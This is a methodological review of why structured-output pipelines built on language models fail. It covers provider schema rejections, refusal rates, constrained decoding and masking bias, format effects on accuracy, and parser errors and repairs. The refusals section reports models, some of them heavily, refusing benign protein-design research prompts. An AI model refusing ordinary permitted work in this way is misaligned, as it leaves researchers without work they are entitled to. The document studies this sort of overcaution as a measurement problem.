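Brach and colleagues also show how easily failures can be miscounted. They sent their test calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the schema attached, so that the provider would enforce it. If the provider turned down a request, their script resent it, asking for JSON without a schema. This happened with 1,704 of the 2,760 completed calls, and an early report of the run gave a schema rejection rate of 62%.

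Of the 1,704 failed requests, 1,459 were rate-limit errors, which are not evidence about the schema. Before a provider can enforce a schema, it has to compile it into rules about what the model may write next. The provider allowed 20 compilations a minute, and the script, with 16 calls in progress at once, exceeded that limit.

That leaves 245 genuine rejections. In 132 of them, the schema was too large or exceeded a compilation limit. In another 89, the schema used an unsupported form of `additionalProperties`, the setting that controls whether a reply may contain extra fields. Other unsupported features caused 14 rejections, and the user's schema was defective in the remaining 10.

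Even with the right count, the rejection rate is uncertain. The 245 rejections are 8.9% of all calls, but that total includes rate-limited calls, whose schemas the provider neither accepted nor rejected. Among the 1,301 calls where it did one or the other, it rejected 18.8%. That rate is probably too high for all calls, because the rate limit mostly hit simple schemas. It stopped 272 of the 493 calls in the simplest of six groups and none of the 32 in the most complex group, where the provider rejected 29. If the provider had rejected the rate-limited calls in each group at the same rate as the group's other calls, it would have rejected about 15% of all calls.

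The success rate for the same run also depends on what counts as a success:

- 38.2%, if every call that needed the second request counts as a failure
- 89.9%, if only genuine schema rejections count as failures, along with replies that did not fit
- 98.3%, if the script checks whatever reply finally came back
- 99.9%, if the total includes only calls whose schema the provider accepted

The 98.3% figure indicates how much of a researcher's table will be filled. The rejection rate is more useful for deciding whether to rely on the provider's schema feature, because every call that uses a rejected schema fails.

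### Refusals

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) compared refusals across 19 models given the same 141 research prompts about protein design. They wrote the prompts in groups of three, 47 groups in all, and changed only the target within each group. One group, for example, concerns designing a protein that binds to a human receptor, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium or a bacterial toxin. The researchers call these three levels benign, borderline and dual-use, meaning useful for both research and harm.

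Each model received every prompt five times, with the same short system prompt, and answered in ordinary text. Three other models then classified each reply, and the majority classification was used. Six of the 13,395 planned replies are missing because of timeouts.

Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. The table shows ten of the 19 models, each with about 705 replies, or 235 per level.

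| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% |
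| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Weidener and colleagues define a refusal differently in different parts of the paper. In the table, refusals are replies that decline outright or deflect to another task, and they made up 30.2% of all replies. This figure excludes the 15.8% that answered only in part and the 1.3% that were off-topic, truncated or empty. A study that needs complete answers would lose all three groups, or 47% of the replies.

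The rows matter more than the overall range for comparing the three risk levels. Grok 4.20 answered 97% of the benign prompts and 18% of the dual-use ones, so an analysis of its valid runs would cover mostly benign prompts. The rates also go out of date. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 refused almost exactly the same prompts, but Opus 4.7 refused benign ones more than twice as often.

### The model or the access path?

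After adjusting for task and risk level, Weidener and colleagues estimate that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's four models as for the others. The 95% interval is 5.7 to 77.6 after accounting for the small number of models. They attribute the gap to the access path as a whole, which includes the model, the API, any instructions the provider adds and any filters that act before or after the model writes.

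They point out that 2,218 of the 2,223 Anthropic refusals had the same reason code, "safety policy", which suggests a filter with standard responses rather than a model that weighs each case. They also tried four other system prompts on a subset of the prompts and five of the models. The two Anthropic models' overall refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, while the other three models' rates varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points.

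Both arguments are weaker than they look. The uniformity comes partly from the coding, because the researchers' rules automatically assigned the "safety policy" code to replies that a content filter had blocked. In the test of system prompts, the Anthropic models refused every borderline and dual-use prompt regardless of the system prompt's wording, so their refusal rates could vary only on the benign third of the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused between 41.7% and 61.7% of those benign prompts, depending on the wording.

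The raw replies from the same test are better evidence. The great majority of Anthropic refusals came back with a content-filter marker and no text from the model, so a filter did act. Finding out how the model would have behaved without the filter would require sending the same prompts to the same model through two access paths, which Weidener and colleagues leave to future work. Until then, a paper that reports a refusal rate for Claude should also name the service the researchers used to access it.

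Current models rarely refuse harmless tasks. On *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a set of questions that are easy for people, Claude Fable 5.2 refused 0.64% of the time and reached the output limit 0.12% of the time. Nine models from OpenAI and Google never refused, and each reached the output limit at most 0.40% of the time.

Even rates this low can affect scores. The exam's main score gives credit for a family of related questions only if the model is consistently right, so a single refusal can lose the credit for the whole family. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. Fewer than 1% of its replies were refused or truncated, but counting them all as correct would raise its score by 3.2 points, to 76.9%.

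### Why the rates cannot be pooled

An average failure rate across these studies would not describe any real pipeline, because the same model's rate can differ widely between them. Singh and colleagues gave GPT-5 Mini a limit of 2,048 tokens and the lowest reasoning effort, and its pass rate was 0.972. In *STEMGym* (2026), where models decide how to operate a simulated electron microscope, GPT-5 Mini failed nearly 100% of the time even after retries, and the researchers excluded it. Their limit was 1,024 tokens, and they suspect truncation in some cases. In others, the model wrote clean JSON that the parser failed to read. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 66.1% of its attempts in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* but had no failures after retries in 150 episodes of STEMGym.

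One model or task can also dominate a pooled rate. The 28.2% in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* counts every attempt equally, and Haiku made extra attempts because it kept failing. Weighting the nine models equally gives an average of 16.7%. The average in Temkit's study would also depend on the weights, because the rates differed so much between models.

The studies also count different things. In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026), one trial is a long exchange among several models. Of 135 original trials in a judging task, 23 produced no usable data, and the researchers replaced four more that had too few valid replies. The final 112 trials contain no failed replies, so the failure rate is a fifth of the trials before these exclusions and zero after them.

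A failed answer can also remove valid answers from the analysis. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, asked models how much responsibility and blame each person in a story deserves. An invalid answer removes one question from their accuracy score, but the whole story from their measure of how well a model ranks the people in it. If 2% of answers fail independently and each story has three people, the ranking measure loses 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, of the stories.

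Published rates can help researchers decide what to check first, such as long inputs, deep schemas, sensitive topics and low token limits. To estimate the rate in their own study, they need a pilot with the same prompts, models, settings and parser.

### Putting an interval on a pilot's rate

Suppose a researcher makes *n* pilot calls and a share *p* of them fail. The Wilson interval, which Weidener and colleagues use for their refusal rates, gives a range for the true rate:

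    [ p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. If 6 of 300 calls fail, *p* is 0.02 and the interval runs from 0.9% to 4.3%. A study of 10,000 runs would have about 90 to 430 failures at those rates. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 0.4% to 3.6%, which is too low at both ends. If no calls fail in the pilot, the simpler formula gives an interval from zero to zero, even though later calls could still fail.

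If a pilot of 300 calls has no failures, the upper limit on the true failure rate *r* can be calculated directly. The chance that all 300 calls succeed is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *r* is 0.99%. The pilot is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, which would mean some 980 failed runs in a grid the size of Temkit's. Dividing 3 by the number of calls gives approximately the same limit. The Wilson formula gives a slightly higher limit of 1.3% because it leaves 2.5% on each side instead of 5% on one.

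In a small sample, the observed refusal rate can differ from the true rate by several percentage points. A separate part of RefusalBench used 15 prompts that any careful model should refuse. Llama 3.3 70B refused once in 75 tries, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.2% to 7.2%. Several models refused all 75 times, which gives an interval of 95.1% to 100%.

These calculations assume that the calls are independent. Repeated calls with the same prompt usually are not, because a prompt that triggers a refusal once will probably do so again. The 75 tries in RefusalBench are five repetitions of 15 prompts, so the true intervals are likely to be wider. If a pilot runs 60 items five times each, and all repetitions of an item succeed or fail together, its 300 calls provide only 60 independent observations. The upper limit on the failure rate after a pilot with no failures is then 3/60, or 5%. If a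 pilot only has to measure the failure rate, 300 different items are better than 60 repeated ones.

The limit also applies only to the mix of calls in the pilot. A pilot of 300 calls drawn at random from the hotel study would have included only one or two from the ranking task with phi3:mini, and would most likely have shown no failures. To catch a problem like that, the pilot has to cover each combination of model and condition separately. If 60 calls on different items all succeed for one combination, that rules out a failure rate much above 5% for it. With only 25 calls, a combination that fails 5% of the time would show no failures in more than a quarter of pilots.

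## Having the provider enforce a schema

Many of the malformed outputs counted so far came from pipelines that only described the schema in the prompt. A provider can also enforce the schema while the model generates its output. This prevents most malformed output, but it can also change the content of the answers.

The loosest option is to ask for JSON in the prompt, but the model may still add a code fence or rename a field. JSON mode is stricter and makes the provider return valid JSON, but OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) warns that the reply may not fit a particular schema. For example, `{"answer": "no"}` is acceptable in JSON mode even if the pipeline expects a field called `verdict`. The strictest option is schema enforcement, where the researcher sends the schema with the request. OpenAI recommends this over JSON mode whenever possible, and Anthropic guarantees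 that replies will fit the schema because it uses constrained decoding.

### Constrained decoding step by step

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software around it draws one. Constrained decoding adds a filter before the draw:

1. The software translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that define which strings are valid.
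2. Before each token, a parser compares the text so far with the grammar and lists the tokens that could still lead to a complete valid reply.
3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is known as masking.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and draws a token.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the reply is complete.

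Suppose the model in the forum example has written `{"verdict": "` and the schema allows only "yes" and "no". The model gives "no" a probability of 50%, "yes" 30%, "It" (as in "It depends") 15% and all other tokens combined 5%. Masking leaves "no" and "yes", whose probabilities sum to 80%. After rescaling, "no" has 0.50/0.80 = 62.5% and "yes" has 37.5%.

The filter needs the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every step. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out that services such as OpenAI's API do not give users these probabilities, so researchers using hosted models have to rely on the provider's implementation.

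### Coverage and compliance

Implementations differ in which schemas they accept and how reliably they enforce them. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) measured both in *JSONSchemaBench*, using almost 10,000 schemas from real software. *Declared coverage* is the share of schemas that an implementation accepts without an error. *Empirical coverage* is the share of schemas that it accepts and for which the output fits the schema. The *compliance rate* is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage, which gives the share of accepted schemas that produce valid output.

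The table shows results for two groups of schemas from GitHub. The easy ones have 10 to 30 fields and the hard ones 100 to 500. Guidance and XGrammar are open-source engines.

| Engine | Easy: accepted | Easy: compliance | Hard: accepted | Hard: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (schema in prompt) | 100% | 65% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 90% | 96% | 60% | 69% |
| XGrammar | 91% | 87% | 69% | 41% |
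| OpenAI | 30% | 97% | 9% | 100% |
| Gemini | 8% | 88% | under 1% | not reported |

OpenAI rejected most of the schemas, but its outputs nearly always matched the ones it accepted. Geng and colleagues conclude that the commercial providers chose to support only the features they could enforce reliably. XGrammar accepted far more of the hard schemas, but most of the resulting outputs did not match them.

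The figures date from late 2024, and providers have probably extended their coverage since. In the 2026 test described earlier, Anthropic's API rejected roughly 15% of the web-scraping schemas. The open-source engines also ran with a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, so their results are not directly comparable with those of OpenAI and Gemini. The organisation that hosts the benchmark's code also makes Guidance, the engine that did best overall.

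Most studies use only one or a few schemas, so one test call per schema is enough to check whether the provider accepts it. Researchers need to check every reply against the schema, however, because an engine can accept a schema and enforce only part of it. Geng and colleagues call such an engine *under-constrained*. If it ignores the maximum for `confidence`, for example, it can return a value of 110. On an official set of test cases covering 43 groups of schema features, XGrammar allowed JSON that violated the schema in 38 groups, and Guidance did so in one.

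An *over-constrained* engine blocks replies that the schema allows, which is harder to notice. If an engine wrongly blocked decimals, a model could never report a confidence of 72.5, yet all its replies would pass the schema check. Each open-source engine in the benchmark blocked some valid JSON in 5 to 18 of the groups.

### Failures that remain

Enforcing a schema doesn't prevent truncation or refusals by a provider's filter, so the pipeline still has to check the stop reason first. It also doesn't always raise the pass rate. GPT-5.4 scored lower on the meeting transcripts with enforcement than without it.

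Enforcing a schema can even cause truncation. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, asked a model to predict how a group of people would rate a text. When they turned on schema enforcement in vLLM, a program for running models, the model sometimes wrote newlines until it reached the token limit. JSON allows any amount of whitespace between its elements, so the grammar never blocked the next newline. Masking had probably removed the tokens the model preferred and left whitespace as the most likely option. The researchers went back to asking for JSON in the prompt.

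A reply can follow the schema and still contain wrong values. In one of Ruiz and colleagues' tasks, the model had to spread a total weight of 1 over eleven possible ratings. Only 86.2% of the replies met the requirements. The rest often failed because the weights did not sum to exactly 1, even though the JSON was correct. Enforcing a schema would not have fixed this, because schema rules cannot constrain a sum.

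Masking can introduce errors. Geng and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a model that is about to write "89,000" where the schema requires a plain number. The engine blocks the comma after "89", and the model, which would not normally write the number without one, may continue to "890000", which is ten times too large.

### How masking changes the answers

Masking checks whether a token can lead to a valid reply, but not how likely the model is to produce one after it. Suppose the schema allows only the verdicts "Yes" and "No". Without masking, the model starts with "Y" 40% of the time and always completes it to "Yes". It starts with "N" 60% of the time, but writes "No" in only 10% of those cases. In the other 90% it writes something invalid, such as "Not in most forums".

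| | Yes | No | No valid verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without enforcement, all runs | 40% | 6% | 54% |
| Without enforcement, valid runs only | 87% | 13% | – |
| With masking | 40% | 60% | – |

Both first letters can lead to a valid verdict, so masking leaves their probabilities at 40% and 60%. Once the model has written "N", it can only continue to "No", so every reply that would have been "Not in most forums" becomes "No".

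Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, show what it would take to preserve the model's own distribution over valid replies. The software would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, left to itself, would go on to complete a valid reply. For "N" this gives

    (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.06 / 0.46 = 13%

Masking in effect replaces the 0.1 with 1, and does the same for any token that could lead to a valid reply. *AdapTrack* (2025) describes the goal as keeping the odds between any two valid replies the same as in the unconstrained model. In the example, the odds of "Yes" to "No" are 40 to 6, and masking changes them to 40 to 60.

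Park and colleagues also showed the effect with a real model, Mixtral 8x7B. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. The share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30%, because the model often began with 0 and could then only complete the string as 00000.

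Better methods exist, but they are slow or need access to the provider's software. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Parser Already Knows* that methods that correct the distribution by repeated sampling can take up to 20 times as long as masking. They trained a small add-on that estimates the chance of completing a valid reply from information the parser already has. By a standard measure of difference, the add-on brought the output four to five times closer to the model's own distribution than masking did, and it took at most 1.25 times as long. It adjusts the probability of each token, so researchers using a hosted model would have to wait for the provider to adopt it.

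The 13% may not be the right estimate for a study either. A researcher would get the same figure by running the model without enforcement and dropping every reply that does not fit, which is complete-case analysis. That approach discards the 54 hedged replies in 100 runs, while masking counts them all as "No". If "Not in most forums" means that the comment is usually unacceptable, "No" may be the better reading. The hedging is visible only in the unconstrained replies.

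A pilot without enforcement can give an upper limit on the distortion. Masking never lowers the probability of a valid reply, because it divides each allowed token's probability by the total for all allowed tokens, which is at most 1. Together, the valid replies gain the probability that invalid replies would have had. If 2% of replies fail the schema without enforcement, masking can therefore move any verdict's share by at most two percentage points from its share among valid runs. In the example, the limit is 54 points and the actual shift is 47. The limit holds if the prompt and settings stay the same, the provider changes nothing except the masking, and the replies run to completion. Sampling error in the pilot adds further uncertainty.

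### Schemas with no way to decline

A grammar that requires the output to start with a curly bracket prevents the model from opening with a refusal such as "I'm not comfortable". Unless the provider offers a separate way to refuse, as OpenAI does, the model has to give a verdict. *Structured outputs create false confidence*, a blog post by the software vendor BoundaryML, gives the example of a program that extracts data from receipts and receives a picture of an elephant. In free text the model could point out the mistake, but a schema for receipts has no field for that.

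Suppose a model without enforcement gives 420 "yes" verdicts, 280 "no" verdicts and 300 refusals in 1,000 runs. Among the valid runs, 60% are "yes". With enforcement, all 1,000 runs return a verdict. If the former refusals split into 60 "yes" and 240 "no", the share of "yes" falls to 48%. The failure rate is zero, and the results table doesn't mark the 300 verdicts that would have been refusals without enforcement.

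Adding an explicit value for declining gives the model an alternative:

    {
      "verdict": {"type": "string",
                  "enum": ["yes", "no", "cannot_answer"]},
      "confidence": {"type": ["number", "null"]}
    }

The model can now decline in a form that the parser reads, so the researcher can count how often it declines and on which items. Without the `null`, the model would have to make up a confidence for a verdict it did not give. Leaving the field out instead may not be possible. When OpenAI introduced schema enforcement, developers had to list every field as required, as Willison noted in *OpenAI structured outputs*.

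The prompt has to explain the new `cannot_answer` value. Masking spreads the probability of "I'm not comfortable" across the tokens the grammar allows, in proportion to their existing probabilities, rather than transferring it to `cannot_answer`, and the model is unlikely to start writing `cannot_answer` if the prompt doesn't mention it.

An explicit value for abstaining also changes the question, much as a "don't know" option does in a survey. A model may return it for borderline comments that it would otherwise have classified. Running a pilot with and without the value shows how many verdicts it replaces. Separate values for "not enough information" and "prefer not to judge" would help distinguish hedges from refusals.

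### Does a required format lower accuracy?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the dispute by reporting that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in JSON or a similar format. The reasoning tasks were solving school mathematics problems, joining the last letters of several words, and tracking objects as people swap them. On these, JSON mode usually gave the worst results and ordinary prose the best. On classification tasks, which are closer to what many researchers use models for, JSON mode did about as well as prose or better.

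Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put "answer" before "reason" every time, so it answered before reasoning. Scores were higher with an enforced schema than in JSON mode. GPT-4o-mini scored 94.6% on the mathematics problems in prose, 87.0% in JSON mode and 91.7% with an enforced schema. On the last-letter task, the enforced schema gave the highest score.

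Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, a company that makes tools for structured output. He objected that the prompts for prose and JSON were different. One of the JSON prompts told the model that it "must use the tool" but did not name a tool, mention JSON or give a schema. When he reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, structured output scored one, four and three percentage points higher. These differences are small. Four points on the 150-question last-letter task is six questions.

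Kurt also showed how much the parser matters in such comparisons. Tam and colleagues had used a second model to extract the answers. On one set of their saved prose replies, accuracy was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with the second model and 61% with a more flexible set of patterns. Kurt wrote the flexible patterns after looking at the replies the strict one had missed, so the 61% may be somewhat too high. Still, the choice of parser changed the score far more than enforcement did in his own tests.

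Geng and colleagues then ran the same three tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts based on Kurt's. Guidance raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points on each task, and the other engines raised it by 0 to 3.6 points. The prompt asked for JSON both with and without enforcement, so these comparisons measure the effect of enforcement but not any harm from asking for JSON.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They compared accuracy with free prose, with a prompt that asked for a format, and with the same prompt plus enforcement. On six open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. In 36 of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, the effect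 appeared with the prompt alone. Most of the loss therefore came from the request for a format, and improving the decoder would recover little of it.

Three of the four hosted models in the test lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast were also slightly more accurate with enforced JSON than in free prose. GPT-5.4-nano did well with enforced JSON, but its mathematics score dropped by 59 points with an enforced XML grammar. It wrote placeholders instead of answers, such as a statement that it would solve the problem by algebra. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training covered structured output only in JSON.

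*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports much larger losses. On hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, but Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% without JSON to 52.5% with it. Fan's prompt may explain why this differs from Lee and colleagues' result for the same model. It required a long reply with fields for the known values, the approach and a check of every step, and many of Haiku's replies hit the token limit. Lee and colleagues asked for little more than the reasoning and an answer. When Fan's scoring could not read an answer field, it took the last number in the reply, so a truncated reply could count as a wrong answer instead of a failed run.

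Truncation does not explain everything. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points in Fan's test, and the loss remained when a higher token limit had eliminated truncation. The way of requesting structure also made a large difference for this model:

| Output mode, GPT-4o-mini | Correct | Average or median tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free prose | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode | 51% | 436 |
| Long schema in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
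| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

In a forced function call, the model must reply with only the function's arguments, and here it left out its reasoning. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, but the result is a warning for anyone who enforces a schema with only an answer field on a model that does not reason before replying.

The evidence suggests that enforcing a simple JSON schema on a current hosted model reduces accuracy little or not at all. Very hard tasks may be an exception. In Fan's test, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, although the difference was only seven problems out of 133.

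Where reasoning matters, letting the model reason before it has to follow the format recovers most of the loss. A reasoning field before the answer field is not enough, since Fan's schema and those of Lee and colleagues already had one and the loss still occurred. The simplest way is to turn on hidden reasoning, if the model offers it. In Lee and colleagues' tests on open-weight models, this improved accuracy significantly in 43 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 11. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) propose letting the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, and enforcing the format only from there. A researcher with a hosted model can get a similar effect with two calls, one for a free answer and one to convert it to JSON. Lee and colleagues found this safer than hidden reasoning, as it improved accuracy significantly in 42 of the 72 comparisons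 and lowered it in only two. However, the second call can change the content. When Ruiz and colleagues had one model reformat another's reasoning, it sometimes rephrased or shortened the text, so the pipeline should save the first reply as well.

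## Parsing, repairing and retrying

Researchers need code to extract the answer from each reply, even when the provider enforces a schema. This code can make two kinds of error. It can reject a reply that contains a usable answer, which inflates the failure rate. It can also extract an answer from a reply that contains none, which lowers the failure rate and adds a false value to the data.

### Rejecting usable answers

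*BERT-as-a-Judge* measures the first error on a large scale. The researchers gave 15 tests to 36 open-weight models and asked them to end each reply with "Final answer:" and the answer. They then extracted the answer with a regular expression (regex), a pattern that a program searches for in text.

On multiple-choice questions and questions about a passage, the regex rarely failed for medium and large models. On mathematics problems with open-ended answers, it failed on more than 60% of replies from Llama-3 70B and about 20% of those from Qwen-3 32B. Some of these failures may have occurred because replies were cut off at the 2,048-token limit.

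The researchers also had another model mark every reply against the correct answer. People checked 3,212 of these marks and agreed with 97.5%. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost because the regex found nothing ("parsing") or because the extracted text did not match the correct answer ("matching"). The last column is the average change in rank among the 36 models.

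| Model | Task | Lost in parsing | Lost in matching | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | mathematics | 29.0 | 1.4 | down 13.3 |
| Qwen-3 32B | mathematics | 2.6 | 7.7 | up 2.8 |
| Qwen-3 32B | multiple choice | 0.5 | 23.3 | down 17.6 |
| Gemma-3 4B | questions about a passage | 0.0 | 30.8 | down 1.5 |
| Gemma-3 4B | multiple choice | 0.2 | gained 0.5 | up 6.2 |

The failure rate alone is a poor predictor of how many points a model loses. Llama-3 70B lost 29 points to unreadable replies in mathematics, so nearly half of those replies must have contained a correct answer. Qwen-3 32B had a failure rate of about 20% but lost only 2.6 points, so most of its unreadable replies were wrong. Gemma-3 4B had no parsing failures on the passage questions but still lost almost a third of the scale, because its answers were often too wordy to match the reference.

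A large study of calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had failures on a similar scale. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) asked 80 models for an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options. They dropped every reply from which they could not extract all the values they needed, which removed 17% of replies on average. Some models implied an answer without stating it, some returned nothing, and some, particularly reasoning models, ran out of tokens. Qwen3-0.6B gave up to 5,000 invalid replies to the test's 12,032 questions.

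Tao and colleagues drew random subsets of GPT-4.1-mini's replies to show that the remaining replies were enough, and found stable results with at least half of the questions. But the dropped replies were not a random subset. If reasoning models ran out of tokens mostly on hard questions, their scores cover mainly the easier ones. Losing hard questions could explain why Phi-4-reasoning scored 91.5%, against 84.6% for the much larger DeepSeek-reasoner, although this can't be confirmed from the score alone.

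### Finding answers that are not there

The first regex that Tao and colleagues list for extracting the answer letter accepts any capital from A to J after the word "answer", so it would extract option I from "Answer: I am not sure".

A model that reads replies can make the same kind of error. Tao and colleagues had Llama 4 Maverick rate how certain each reply sounded. It tended to rate replies that ignored the instructions as uncertain, and many of those were also wrong. This made Qwen3-0.6B, which was bad at following instructions, seem better than Qwen3-32B at recognizing its own wrong answers. The ratings separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.763 for the smaller model and 0.705 for the larger one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' own stated confidence reversed the order, with scores of 0.526 for the smaller model and 0.689 for the larger one.

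Refusals are a particular risk when the answer is a number. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked models to estimate how people in each of 90 societies would rate 150 scenarios, such as kissing in a public park. The scale ran from −2.5 to 2.5, and the prompt asked for nothing but the estimate. GPT-5 refused in words 195 times, or in 0.24% of its calls. A refusal might look like this:

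    I can't speak for a whole nationality, but most people would say about 1.5.

A parser that takes the first number it finds would record 1.5, which is an estimate for people in general, although the question was about one society. Recording such numbers would bias the results toward the study's main finding, that models make societies look too alike. Eriksson and colleagues therefore counted only replies that consisted of a bare number. This rule discarded little data, since the other three models returned a bare number on every call.

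Searching for typical refusal phrases is less reliable than accepting only answers that meet a strict rule for validity. In one study described later, the code missed refusals because it searched for "can't" with a straight apostrophe and the model wrote it with a curly one.

### A fault that lost most of the ratings

Eriksson and colleagues also had a separate, much larger parsing problem. Their code had filled the rating column for only 15.6% of the 67,340 GPT-5 calls in the main collection. They developed two hypotheses from these incomplete data, preregistered them for a test on three other models, and only then discovered the fault. They had saved every raw reply, so they could parse them all again.

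| GPT-5 result | Incomplete ratings | All ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between estimated and surveyed differences | 0.209 | 0.27 |
| Estimated spread between societies, as a share of the surveyed spread | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Link between a scenario's vulgarity and the model's accuracy (partial correlation) | 0.464 | 0.52 |

The conclusions still held, and results from the other three models confirmed both hypotheses. Noise probably explains most of the change. Each combination of society and scenario was meant to have five ratings, but the fault left fewer than one on average. Estimates based on fewer replies vary more, which widens the apparent spread between societies and weakens correlations.

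All 10,503 ratings stored in the column matched the raw replies, so checking only the accepted values would not have revealed the fault.

### Checking a parser by hand

A hand check therefore has to cover both accepted and rejected replies, and it has to do so in every condition of the study:

1. In each condition, draw a random sample of the replies that the parser accepted and another of those that it rejected.
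2. Mix the samples and hide the condition, the parser's value and whether the parser accepted the reply.
3. Have a person read each raw reply and write down the answer it contains, or "none".
4. Compare these readings with the parser's output, separately for each condition and each answer.

Human readers make mistakes too, so it helps to have two people read at least part of the sample. *BERT-as-a-Judge* examined 80 cases in which a person and the marking model disagreed, and attributed 19% to a misreading by the person and 17% to one by the model.

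Suppose one condition of the forum study has 1,000 replies, of which the parser accepts 900 and rejects 100. A reader checks all the rejected replies and finds a clear verdict in 60. The reader also checks 100 of the accepted replies and finds three hedges that the parser recorded as verdicts. At that rate, about 27 of the 900 accepted replies are hedges and 873 are real verdicts. With the 60 that the parser missed, the condition has about 933 usable answers, and the parser lost 6.4% of them.

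The estimate of 27 false verdicts is rough. Three errors in a sample of 100 give a Wilson interval of 1.0% to 8.5%, or about 9 to 76 false verdicts. A larger sample of accepted replies would narrow the interval.

Parsing errors matter most if they favour one answer. If a model answers "yes" and "no" equally often and the parser misses 10% of the "yes" answers but none of the "no" answers, the measured share of "yes" is 45/95, or 47.4%. The parser in Temkit's study had this kind of bias, as a later section explains. A comparison between conditions can remain roughly valid if the error is the same size in both, but not if the parser works well on the short replies in one condition and badly on the long replies in the other.

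After fixing the parser, the researcher should run it on all the saved replies and check the results on a new sample, because the old sample can show only that the parser now handles mistakes someone has already seen.

### Repairs, ranked by what they assume

Researchers can repair many rejected replies, but some repairs add information that the model did not give. The table starts with the repairs that require the fewest assumptions.

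| Repair | Example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a code fence | keep the JSON between the backticks | the fence has no meaning |
| Fix a bracket or comma | add a missing `}` at the end | only punctuation is missing |
| Fill in a default | set a missing `confidence` to 50 | the model would have given a typical value |
| Pick a random option | record "yes" or "no" by coin toss | chance is a fair stand-in for the answer |
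| Ask a second model | have it extract the verdict from the prose | the second model reads correctly, and equally well in all conditions |

Removing a code fence is safe if the reply contains only one JSON object. If the model wrote a draft and then a corrected version, the code needs a rule for choosing between them.

Fixing a bracket is safe only if the model had finished. Take a reply that ends here:

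    {"verdict": "no", "confidence": 8

Adding the bracket gives valid JSON with a confidence of 8, which passes the schema check. But if the reply was truncated, the model may have been about to write 85. This is also why the stop reason should be checked before any repair, and why truncated replies should not be repaired.

Replacing missing values with a default means inventing data. If 10% of replies lack a confidence value and the code enters 50 for each, the average moves towards 50 and the distribution gains a spike there that looks as if the model produced it. It is better to keep the verdict and leave the confidence blank.

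According to *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026), standard protocols for multiple-choice tests pick a random option when they cannot extract an answer. Suppose a test has four options per question, and a model gives readable answers to 80% of the questions and gets 90% of those right. Picking randomly for the rest gives a score of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 77%. Counting the failures as wrong gives 72%, and dropping them gives 90%. In a study of opinions, where no answer is correct, picking randomly between "yes" and "no" moves every result towards 50%.

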